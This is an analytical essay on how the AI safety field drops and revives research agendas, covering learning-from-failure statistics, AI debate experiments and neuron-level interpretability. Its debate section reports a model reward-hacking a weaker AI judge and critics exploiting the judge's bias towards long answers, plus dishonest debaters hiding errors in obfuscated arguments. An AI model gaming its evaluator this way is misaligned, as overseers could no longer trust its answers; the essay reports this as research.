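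Suppose 10% of ideas are good, whether experimental or theoretical. An experimental team that needs two years to test each idea can try ten in 20 years, so the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. A theoretical team that needs ten years per idea can try only two, so its chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Circumstances also changed in favour of experiments. Jamie Bernardi pointed out to McLean that today's AI doesn't much resemble the agents in the old theories, which reason from first principles to maximise a reward. Today's AI learns from huge amounts of data, much of it written by people, so mathematics about ideal agents may describe the wrong thing. Hubinger defended the early theorists on the grounds that they had no capable models to study, which is also a reason to study such models now that they exist.

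MIRI's history supports this case better than its critics seem to realise. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. It turned to software partly because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. A field that has to grow quickly can't depend on a few people with unusual research tastes.

This comparison assumes that results from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, which may not hold. If only a quarter of the ideas that pass an experimental test would still work on such systems, the chance of a good idea per attempt falls from 10% to 2.5%. Ten attempts then give a 22% chance of at least one good idea (1 − 0.975¹⁰), hardly better than the theorists' 19%. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it probably differs between problems. Researchers can retest a detector for harmful prompts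 on every new model. But some of MIRI's questions were about how an AI can trust a successor smarter than itself, and researchers won't be able to test those properly until AI systems are designing their successors. By then, the answers may already matter a great deal.

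## Can a field drop a good idea too early?

Researchers who abandon an agenda usually stop collecting evidence about it. If its early results were unlucky, they may never find out, and others will go on thinking the agenda was a bad idea.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, from Mark Twain's remark that after sitting on a hot stove lid, a cat won't sit on a cold one either. They showed that organisations can come to dislike risk and change through ordinary learning, because they repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. Scholars usually blame this dislike on an organisation's culture or its people.

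Researchers who overrate an agenda because of lucky early results tend to correct the mistake, since they continue with it and later results show that it is less good than they thought. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to people who try a disappointing option less often rather than avoiding it completely. Their beliefs are biased too, because they gather less evidence about the options they underrate.

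### What one unlucky result can do

Suppose the field's usual projects are worth 0 on average and a new agenda is worth 0.5. Results are normally distributed around a project's true value with a standard deviation of 1, and researchers drop the agenda if its first result is below 0. This happens with probability Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%, so the field loses almost a third of such agendas after one trial, although all of them are better than the average project.

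The first results of the dropped agendas average −0.64, and since nobody tries them again, that remains the field's estimate. The first results of the other agendas average 1.01, which is too high, but if researchers keep working on all of them, further trials bring the estimate down to 0.5. The field's estimates across all the agendas then average (0.31 × −0.64) + (0.69 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15, when the true value is 0.5.

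A second trial before the decision reduces the loss, but how much depends on what researchers do with the two results.

| Rule | Agendas worth 0.5 that researchers drop | Agendas worth −0.5 that they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by one result | 31% | 31% |
| Judge by the average of two | 24% | 24% |
| Drop only if both results are below 0 | 10% | 52% |
| Judge by the average of four | 16% | 16% |

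Dropping an agenda only after two bad results keeps most of the good agendas, but also more than half of the bad ones. Averaging results reduces both kinds of mistake, though rather slowly.

Frequent reviews make the problem worse, because each review is another chance for bad luck to end good work. If researchers check after every result and stop as soon as the average so far falls below 0, they will eventually drop every agenda worth −0.5, but also about 47% of the agendas worth 0.5.

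The share of abandoned agendas that were good can be much smaller than a third. If only one new agenda in ten is worth 0.5 and the rest are worth −0.5, just 5% of those dropped after one trial deserved another. Reviving an abandoned idea at random usually wastes time.

### The competency trap

A good idea can also lose without any bad luck. In what Levitt and March call a competency trap, an organisation does fairly well with an inferior method, so it practises that method and never gets good enough at a better one to make switching worthwhile. They give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as familiar examples.

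Suppose a team's usual method scores 10 on each project. A new method would score 12 with practice, but the team's first attempt scores only 7, and each project after that adds a point until it reaches 12. The new method does worse for three projects and equally well on the fourth. The team has to complete eight projects before its total score is higher than if it had never switched. A funder who reviews the work after three projects will see three results below 10 and may reasonably advise the team to go back to the old method.

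Levitt and March expect the trap to be weaker when the new method is much better than the old one, or when people learn it quickly. It gets worse when people choose between methods quickly, because they settle on one before they have learned to use the other. AI agents that write research software may weaken the trap by shortening the awkward early stage of using a new method.

### Do connected researchers settle too soon?

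The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how the hot stove effect might work in a whole community. In his model, scientists choose between two methods, one of which succeeds slightly more often. Each scientist uses whichever method seems better, then updates that opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone hears about the same unlucky run of results, they can all abandon the better method at once. Since nobody tests a method they think is worse, nobody then produces the evidence that could bring them back.

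In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that in some conditions a community was more reliable, but took longer to agree, when its members knew less about each other's results.

In the earlier example, suppose five teams each try the agenda worth 0.5 once. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 31% chance of wrongly dropping it, but the chance that all five do is only 0.31⁵ ≈ 0.3%. If they pool their results and act on the average, the chance of wrongly dropping it falls to 13%, but they all drop it together. Sharing results therefore improves each team's decision but makes it much more likely that nobody continues.

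Zollman's 2010 paper on this question discusses research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected for decades that bacteria caused ulcers, but a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea. The study had used a stain that didn't show the bacteria well. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the idea was largely right, and they later won a Nobel Prize.

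Zollman concluded that communities need "transient diversity", in which competing theories survive long enough for a fair test but not forever. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes two ways he gives to achieve this, limiting the information researchers get or having them start with extreme opinions. Doing both made the disagreement last too long and was worse than doing either alone.

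*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the benefit of less communication depends on the numbers chosen for the model. The benefit appeared mainly when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data and two methods of nearly equal quality, and it disappeared when the problem was easier. The paper advised real communities against cutting communication.

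The benefit of pursuing several approaches for a while holds up better across different models. But according to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, diversity does harm when it delays agreement on a theory that works. Funders could coordinate which subjects they support to preserve diversity without hiding any results.

AI safety fits the hard version of Zollman's model fairly well, since its evidence is noisy and its few researchers read much the same forums. But the scientists in the model can see whether a method succeeded, which safety researchers often can't. The model also assumes that each method's success rate never changes, which is doubtful for AI because a method that fails on one generation of AI systems may work on the next.

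### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still tell who had won if each debater exposed the flaws in the other's argument. In a small demonstration, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% when two debaters chose the pixels.

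Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed mathematically that debate could let a judge with limited computing power settle extremely complex problems. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, which real debaters won't have.

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 *Debate update* describes what happened when people played the debaters, partly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they claimed to have meant. The researchers had remedies for both, such as letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued. This made it harder for the opponent to change its story later.

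They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and so has none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

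Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because nearly every step the judge checks is correct in both. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might work only for arguments that are short or that still hold despite a few errors.

Christiano soon left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, and Barnes later founded METR, but other people continued to work on debate. In a later talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described debate between AI systems as his group's main agenda for keeping answers checkable by people. Debate therefore lost momentum but did not reach the state in Zollman's model where nobody tests the idea.

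### What debate experiments have found since 2024

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges 76% of the time, compared with 48%. These gains may have come mostly from debaters quoting the story. In another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly when judges could see the same information as the debaters.

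*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. One model answered programming and logic problems, a critic commented on the answers, and a weaker model judged them. Debate raised judges' scores for separating right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and added nothing in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable.

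In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, both before and after reading an exchange.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, a single AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
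| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement among people is encouraging, but their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. About half of them held a mistaken belief about the general topic before the debate. After the debate, individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 might be due to chance.

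These experiments tested debate only as a way to judge answers. The 2018 proposal was to train models with it, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics problems. In ordinary training with a weaker AI judge, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the judge also received input from a critic, its decisions stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% in ordinary training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% in training that used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

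This worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. A limit of up to 150 words prevented the critic from exploiting this bias, but a critic may need more room to explain a subtle mistake.

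### A partial answer to obfuscation

The theory has advanced further than the experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability. To win, the prover has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If the argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't show which is wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

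*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the rules and strengthened the guarantee. In its example, a debater named Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a claim, and says that 66 do. If most papers do not support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching her. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about just one could change the answer, and Bob's chance of catching her would be only 2%. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

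When Alice has to defend the paper Bob picks by splitting it into 99 further claims, Bob again has a 1/4 chance of following a lie. After three rounds, his chance of following a lie all the way down is 1/4³ = 1/64. If he repeats the debate about 190 times, he has a 95% chance of catching her, even though the full argument has almost a million claims at the bottom.

Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But some correct arguments lose, because the rules reject sensitive arguments such as long conventional mathematical proofs, which can fail because of one false step. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better on such problems if they use human judgement only through questions and answers. So the obstacle from 2020 still prevents debate from doing part of what was originally hoped.

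*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that debate could need very little of the judge's time. If Alice writes out a computation with a million steps and Bob points to one mistake, a judge can decide by reading about 23 bits of the record. However, this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the mistake.

### Reading single neurons

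A neuron in an AI model is a unit that computes one number from the numbers it receives. The simplest way to study a model is to find out which inputs make each neuron respond. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others did this with an image-recognition model in *Zoom In* (2020). Some neurons clearly detected things such as curves, but one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for all its concepts stores unrelated ones in the same neurons. If this is common, researchers can learn little about what a neuron does from knowing what makes it respond.

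Work on language models seemed to confirm that single neurons are hard to interpret. In 2023 OpenAI's automated method could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In a small Anthropic model, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it. Anthropic had also tried redesigning its models to make neurons clearer. Its SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit) paper reported that this partly worked, but the researchers suspected that a later change, which restored the models' performance, had let superposition back in. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

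In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread their early evidence. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron that responds to both cats' faces and cars is detecting a V shape they share. The main example of superposition had been a circuit in which the network seemed to spread its representation of a car across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks that no later part of the network uses that combination. He never saw a second example and knows of no published one.

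Cammarata audited a recent language model and estimated that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". This combination makes sense to someone who knows how it grew, but looks random to someone who sees only the end result. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

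Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. For example, one neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

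Others besides Cammarata have gone back to neurons. In January 2026, months before his essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

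It's too early to say that studying neurons is the better approach. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or part of a word. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models.

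The practical results are decent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although the neurons needed no training. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

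### Were researchers wrong to stop?

Stronger models partly explain both revivals. Language models in 2018 could barely sustain an argument for a page, so nobody could have run Kenton and colleagues' training experiment then. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only their most capable pairings. If an idea is worth −0.5 with old models and 0.5 with new ones, researchers are right to drop it and later return to it. The hot stove effect would then be a concern only for ideas that nobody picked up again.

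This defence is weaker for the theory of debate. The mathematical tool behind Li and colleagues' protocol comes from work on how many queries a computation needs, and a paper they cite had connected it to the amount of work needed to check proofs by 2016. Applying it to debate didn't require a better language model. If more theorists had worked on the problem, they might have found the connection sooner, though that's easy to think now that someone has found it.

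The evidence on neurons is more mixed. Cammarata retrained the old image model with modern design improvements but the same size and data. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, up from almost none. With the original design, the deep layers were still hard to interpret. So the model researchers studied in 2020 really was hard to interpret, even if they were wrong about why.

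For language models, the delay is harder to blame on the models. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron is in Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Researchers could have studied it then, but they didn't have today's tools, including AI agents that can examine thousands of neurons. Rerunning the 2023 tests on the same models with the new tools would help show whether the problem was the old models or the old tools. If the old neurons turn out to be readable, the field gave up because its tools were poor. If not, the field was right about those models but slow to check the later ones.

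The revivals of debate and neuron-reading also can't show how often the field drops good ideas, because successful revivals are another selected sample. Suppose researchers retry 100 abandoned ideas, of which ten are good. A good idea gets promising results 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. On average, 17 ideas will appear to be successful revivals, but only eight will be good and the other nine will be bad ideas with lucky results. People will write about those 17 and mostly forget the other 83. Debate and neuron-reading both attracted attention partly because their recent results were good, so their next results may well be somewhat worse.

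## Would studying more failures correct the lessons?

Rocket launches offer some of the best evidence on learning from failure, because nearly everyone agrees when a rocket has failed. *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared what launch organisations learned from their successes and their failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Launches were less likely to fail at organisations that had already had failures.

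Knowledge gained from failures also lasted longer. After a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If they kept forgetting at those rates, they would have about 70% (0.89³) and 4% (0.34³) left after three years.

Failures may teach more because they make people investigate. In 2002 insulation broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, and NASA hardly looked into the problem. When the same fault destroyed Columbia a few months later and killed its crew of seven, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

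Individuals may learn differently. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others’ Failure*, followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts as they took up a new heart bypass operation performed on a beating heart. They analysed 6,516 operations over ten years, counted a death in hospital as a failure, and adjusted for how ill the patients were.

| Surgeon's past experience | Later results when this rose by one standard deviation |
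|---|---|
| Own successes | 46% better |
| Own failures | 76% worse |
| Colleagues' successes | No clear change |
| Colleagues' failures | 37.5% better |

KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory. People tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or hard cases, so they see little to learn from them, but they blame other people's failures on what those people did. The explanation is plausible, though the data covered only deaths, not what surgeons thought about them. Surgeons did seem to learn more from their own failures if they had many past successes or if their colleagues had also failed often.

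The finding about colleagues matters most for AI safety, where newcomers have to learn mainly from other people's experience. It is also one of the weaker findings, because chance alone could produce a result this strong almost one time in ten if colleagues' failures made no difference.

A separate reason for caution is that researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, and it publishes their answers without checking them.

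People can also distort lessons from failure as they pass them on. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews this literature. It cites the surgeon study as showing that surgeons' own failures improved their later results, but the study's main finding was the opposite.

### How random data can look like learning

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, argues that a common statistical method can find learning where there is none. The method predicts each result from the number of earlier successes and the number of earlier failures.

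Suppose a surgeon fails at exactly every fifth operation, and so never gets better or worse.

| Operation | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Success |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | Failure |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Success |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | Success |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | Failure |

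Operations 5 and 6 both come after four successes. Operation 5 comes after no failures and fails, while operation 6 comes after one failure and succeeds. Comparing them makes the failure look instructive even if the surgeon learned nothing from it, because two operations can follow the same number of successes only if the earlier one failed. If it had succeeded, the later one would follow a higher number.

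If we fit the standard model to these ten operations, each earlier failure appears to lower the chance of another failure by 80 percentage points, and each earlier success appears to raise that chance by 20 points. Real data are messier, but the bias is in the same direction.

Running totals also make the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable. Each total includes all the luck that came before it, so the totals drift rather than settle around an average, and the tests assume no such drift. The tests should give a false positive 5% of the time, but the paper found that they did so closer to half the time in random data that contained no learning.

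The paper then examined American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a death within about a day as a failure. Using the common method on 41,704 transplants at centres that opened during the period, the researchers found strong signs of learning from failure. But when they assigned the deaths to patients at random, the apparent learning was about twice as large, so the result from the real data was not evidence of learning.

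In an alternative analysis of all the roughly 111,700 transplants, the paper tested whether a death made the next transplant at the same centre safer. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day rose by about 0.7 percentage points, from a little over 1%, though this estimate is imprecise. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants made no clear difference. The paper found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

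Transplant centres may still learn from deaths. If a centre takes a year to change a procedure after one, the change won't show up in the next few operations. The data also identified centres but not surgeons.

The paper lists both the launch study and the surgeon study among those that use similar methods, but it didn't reanalyse them, and their extra controls may reduce the fault's effect. The fault makes a person's own failures look helpful and successes look harmful. The launch result deserves more suspicion because it fits this pattern, whereas KC and colleagues found the reverse for surgeons and their own patients.

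So it's plausible that organisations learn from failures, but the best-known statistics don't establish it. Launches are also an unusually easy case because their failures are "hard to conceal", as the University of Colorado Denver puts it in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In AI safety, someone has to find the failures first.

Dahlin and colleagues note that some industries improve much faster than others. The risk of dying in a car accident fell by half over 25 years and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while hospitals made little or no progress against fatal errors. They argue that learning is harder where results often don't reflect the quality of the work. AI safety probably has this problem, as hospitals do.

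### Twelve missing failures

We can work out how far missing cases could change a conclusion, even without finding them. Suppose people in a field remember 22 projects. Practice A succeeded in 9 of 12, or 75%, and practice B in 5 of 10, or 50%. Another 12 projects failed, and nobody remembers which practice they used.

| Missing failures that used A | A's true success rate | B's true success rate |
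|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 23% |
| 6 | 50% | 31% |
| 9 | 43% | 38% |
| 10 | 41% | 42% |
| 12 | 37.5% | 50% |

A's true rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 75%, so the 75% that people remember is the highest it could be. But A still does better than B unless at least ten of the 12 missing projects used A. If each missing project was equally likely to have used either practice, the chance of that is about 2%.

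The lesson is much more likely to be wrong if one practice's failures are more likely to go missing than the other's. If each missing failure has an 80% chance of having used A, the chance that B is really better rises to 56%. Someone who doubts a lesson because failures are missing should therefore also explain why one practice's failures would be harder to see.

An investigator may not need to find all 12. If the first three they trace all used B, then at most nine used A, so A stays ahead. If the first three all used A, the question is still open and it's worth looking for more.

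Nobody knows how many cases are missing, and existing lists of AI safety labs and agendas that ended give only a minimum. If there were seven hidden failures and all of them used A, its success rate would be 9 in 19, or 47%, which is enough to put it behind. Some of the missing cases may also be successes, such as agendas that ordinary AI research absorbed, which would widen the range in the other direction.

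In one case from medicine, counting the failures weakened the lesson without overturning it. In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the full set registered with the American drug regulator. In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive, but only 51% did in the regulator's records. The drugs still worked better than placebos on average, but the published trials had exaggerated the benefit by about a third.

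### What became of 23 grants?

Turner's team could do this because companies had to register trials before anyone knew the results. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a funder's list of grants, which includes each project from the start.

Nuño Sempere used such a list in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), a review of the fund whose slow decision contributed to AI Safety Support's closure. He looked up the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something by the time of his review. Not all of them worked on AI, and one grant supported a community centre in Moscow.

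| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Of the 17 grants with a known outcome, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. Depending on the outcomes of the other six, the true figure is between 48% and 74%. Sempere also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and including them widens the range to between 39% and 79%. He himself gave a lower success rate, 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

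Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure. When he followed up on some of the quiet grants, he found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A missing-cases calculation that assumes the worst could therefore overstate the number of failures.

In the review, grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for also seemed to do much better than the rest, which could help funders decide whom to fund. This is weak evidence because there were only 23 grants, but they include the failures, unlike the cases behind most of the field's advice.

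Sempere did the review quickly, mostly by searching the web, and he thinks a wrong verdict could seriously harm a grantee. So he published only the totals and two sample evaluations, though he showed the full version to some of the fund's managers.

Sempere was surprised that nobody had done such a review before, and hardly anyone has done one since. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Sempere's review covers less than 3% of those grants. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why the managers are leaving and where the remaining money will go, but doesn't assess the earlier grants. It says the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. If so, much of what they learned from the failures will leave with them, although the fund's former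 head will advise its replacement.

Other funders have published partial equivalents:

- The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, went through two groups of its grants one by one. This is the closest match to Sempere's review, though most of the projects have nothing to do with AI and the grantees mainly assessed themselves. Of the first 24 grants it lists, six had sent no new update, about the same share as Sempere's unknowns. One researcher had found the project too hard and returned the money.
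- At Manifund, which lets chosen experts give away small budgets, Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, picked out particular grants, including three "awesome" ones. One was $143,200 for the researchers who went on to found Timaeus, which later raised much more. The review also asks readers to fund the next round. It may be right about all three grants, but it can't show how often such bets pay off.

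The replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund has promised quarterly reports on the impact of its grants, with the first due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that the replacement fund has also agreed to an outside evaluation in early 2027. Giving What We Can had hoped to evaluate several funders of this kind in 2026, but only one of the eight it approached was ready.

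Even after a complete follow-up, people can disagree about what a project achieved. *Review of past grants*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, began with a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI off switches that had produced little. The grant's main evaluator agreed that it looked bad in retrospect. Commenters then disagreed about the effect of Universal Paperclips, a much more successful game on a similar theme, which attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of the game and thought it had almost no traceable effect. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

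### What better records would cost

Cheap remedies exist, and most of them need only a little money and some persistence. Some of the costs in the table are guesses.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A register that lists organisations when they start | 400 hours to set up for 200 organisations | Shows what ended, but seldom why |
| Paid post-mortems | About a month's pay each | The writer may be protecting a reputation |
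| Stopping rules written in advance | Up to twice the time to assess a grant application | A bad rule can end good work |
| Publishing null results | Perhaps a week of work each | Hard to tell a bad idea from a bad experiment |
| Following up every grant | About 2% of the money granted | Some results take years to appear |

The figure for the register assumes two hours per organisation, about what the 2025 Shallow review spent on each entry. It matters that organisations go on the list when they start, because adding them only after they become well known or their closure attracts attention would leave the register with the same gaps as existing lists.

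Post-mortems give the reasons for failures, which a register lacks. The obvious time to pay for one is when an organisation closes, because its staff still remember what happened and may soon need the money. The Center for AI Policy's post-mortem suggests that the effort can be worthwhile, since its writer dropped a blanket criticism of funders while working on it.

Writing up a null result usually takes much less time than repeating the experiment. If an experiment takes three months and the write-up takes a week, four more teams who try it because they haven't heard that it failed will lose a year of work between them. Leaving null results unpublished also makes useless methods look good. If 20 teams test a method that does nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If only positive results are published, readers won't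 know about the failures.

With a stopping rule, a team decides in advance what result would lead it to give up. This makes it harder to call the same decision visionary or reckless depending on how it turned out. An organisation can write a stopping rule for itself in an afternoon, but a funder that wants to tie payments to results has to negotiate. Someone from the Long-Term Future Fund said in the same forum discussion that agreeing on concrete criteria could easily double the time needed to assess an application. The fund was also nervous about demanding money back for poor progress when nobody had defined good progress beforehand.

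The rule should also specify how many attempts count as a fair test. In the earlier example, judging by one result ended 31% of the good agendas, and writing the rule down first wouldn't have prevented that.

Following up on every grant is probably the best value, because the funder already has the names, plans and dates. Commenters in the forum discussion suggested spending between 2% and 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. One of them calculated that 2% of a $1 million yearly budget would be $60,000 over three years, enough to pay a competent person for four to six months. At the same rate, reviewing every grant the Long-Term Future Fund has made would cost about $700,000, or $850 per grant.

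It might be possible to evaluate the grants for less, since the fund's grantees already sent in progress reports every six months. Another commenter proposed emailing grantees their original aims, asking how well they had met them, and checking a random sample of the answers. A sceptic replied that self-assessments are hard to trust, and would prefer an outsider to check only whether each project had happened at all. Sempere couldn't tell even that for a quarter of the grants he reviewed.

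### Can people trust stories of failure?

People who explain their own failures have a stake in the explanation. If attribution theory is right, a founder will tend to blame the funders or the timing, and the funders will tend to blame the founder. Collecting both accounts would help, though the truth needn't lie halfway between them. The most convincing parts are the ones that count against the writer, such as the admission in the Future of Humanity Institute's final report that the institute neglected university politics.

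Dahlin and colleagues found that punitive leaders and organisations discourage people from learning from failure. In a small field where a few funders know most applicants, a frank post-mortem could harm its writer's next application. Funders could promise not to hold honest reports against anyone, but this would help only if applicants believed them.

Since famous failures already get the most attention, it makes sense to collect short accounts of every discontinued lab or agenda in a cohort before paying for long accounts of a few.

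Studying only failures can mislead just as studying only survivors can. Suppose 14 of 20 failed organisations hired quickly, and so did 28 of 40 survivors. The rate is 70% in both groups, so fast hiring doesn't help predict which organisations last, but someone who looked only at the failures could mistake it for a cause. Post-mortems can suggest causes, but testing them requires the same facts about survivors.

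### Too few cases, and old ones

Even complete records would leave AI safety with few cases. If practices A and B in the example were equally good, A would still be at least that far ahead among the 22 visible projects about 22% of the time by chance. To tell a 60% success rate from a 40% one reliably, a researcher would need roughly 100 cases of each practice. The whole field has perhaps 200 organisations, and they follow many more than two practices, so counting failures can correct only large errors.

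Investigators can still learn a lot from one failure if they can trace what went wrong. The Columbia disaster investigators didn't need a large sample, because they could follow a piece of insulation to the damage it caused. Some failures in AI safety also have traceable causes, such as the coding error that reversed a model's reward and the late reply that a donor mistook for a rejection. But investigating a single closure, however carefully, can't show whether advocacy works.

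Studying near misses would add more cases. Vinit Desai, one of the two researchers behind the launch study, advises organisations to analyse near misses and small failures rather than wait for big ones. But the study found that organisations did this badly.

Old cases may no longer apply. The video game grant dates from July 2022, when there was so much money that funders had trouble finding good projects. Its evaluator would probably refuse it now, partly because that has changed. One Astral Codex Ten grantee, a team building software to check the design of drug trials, switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. Another now finds the original plan for an automated tutoring system "very quaint". Funders would learn little about what to fund today by judging either plan.

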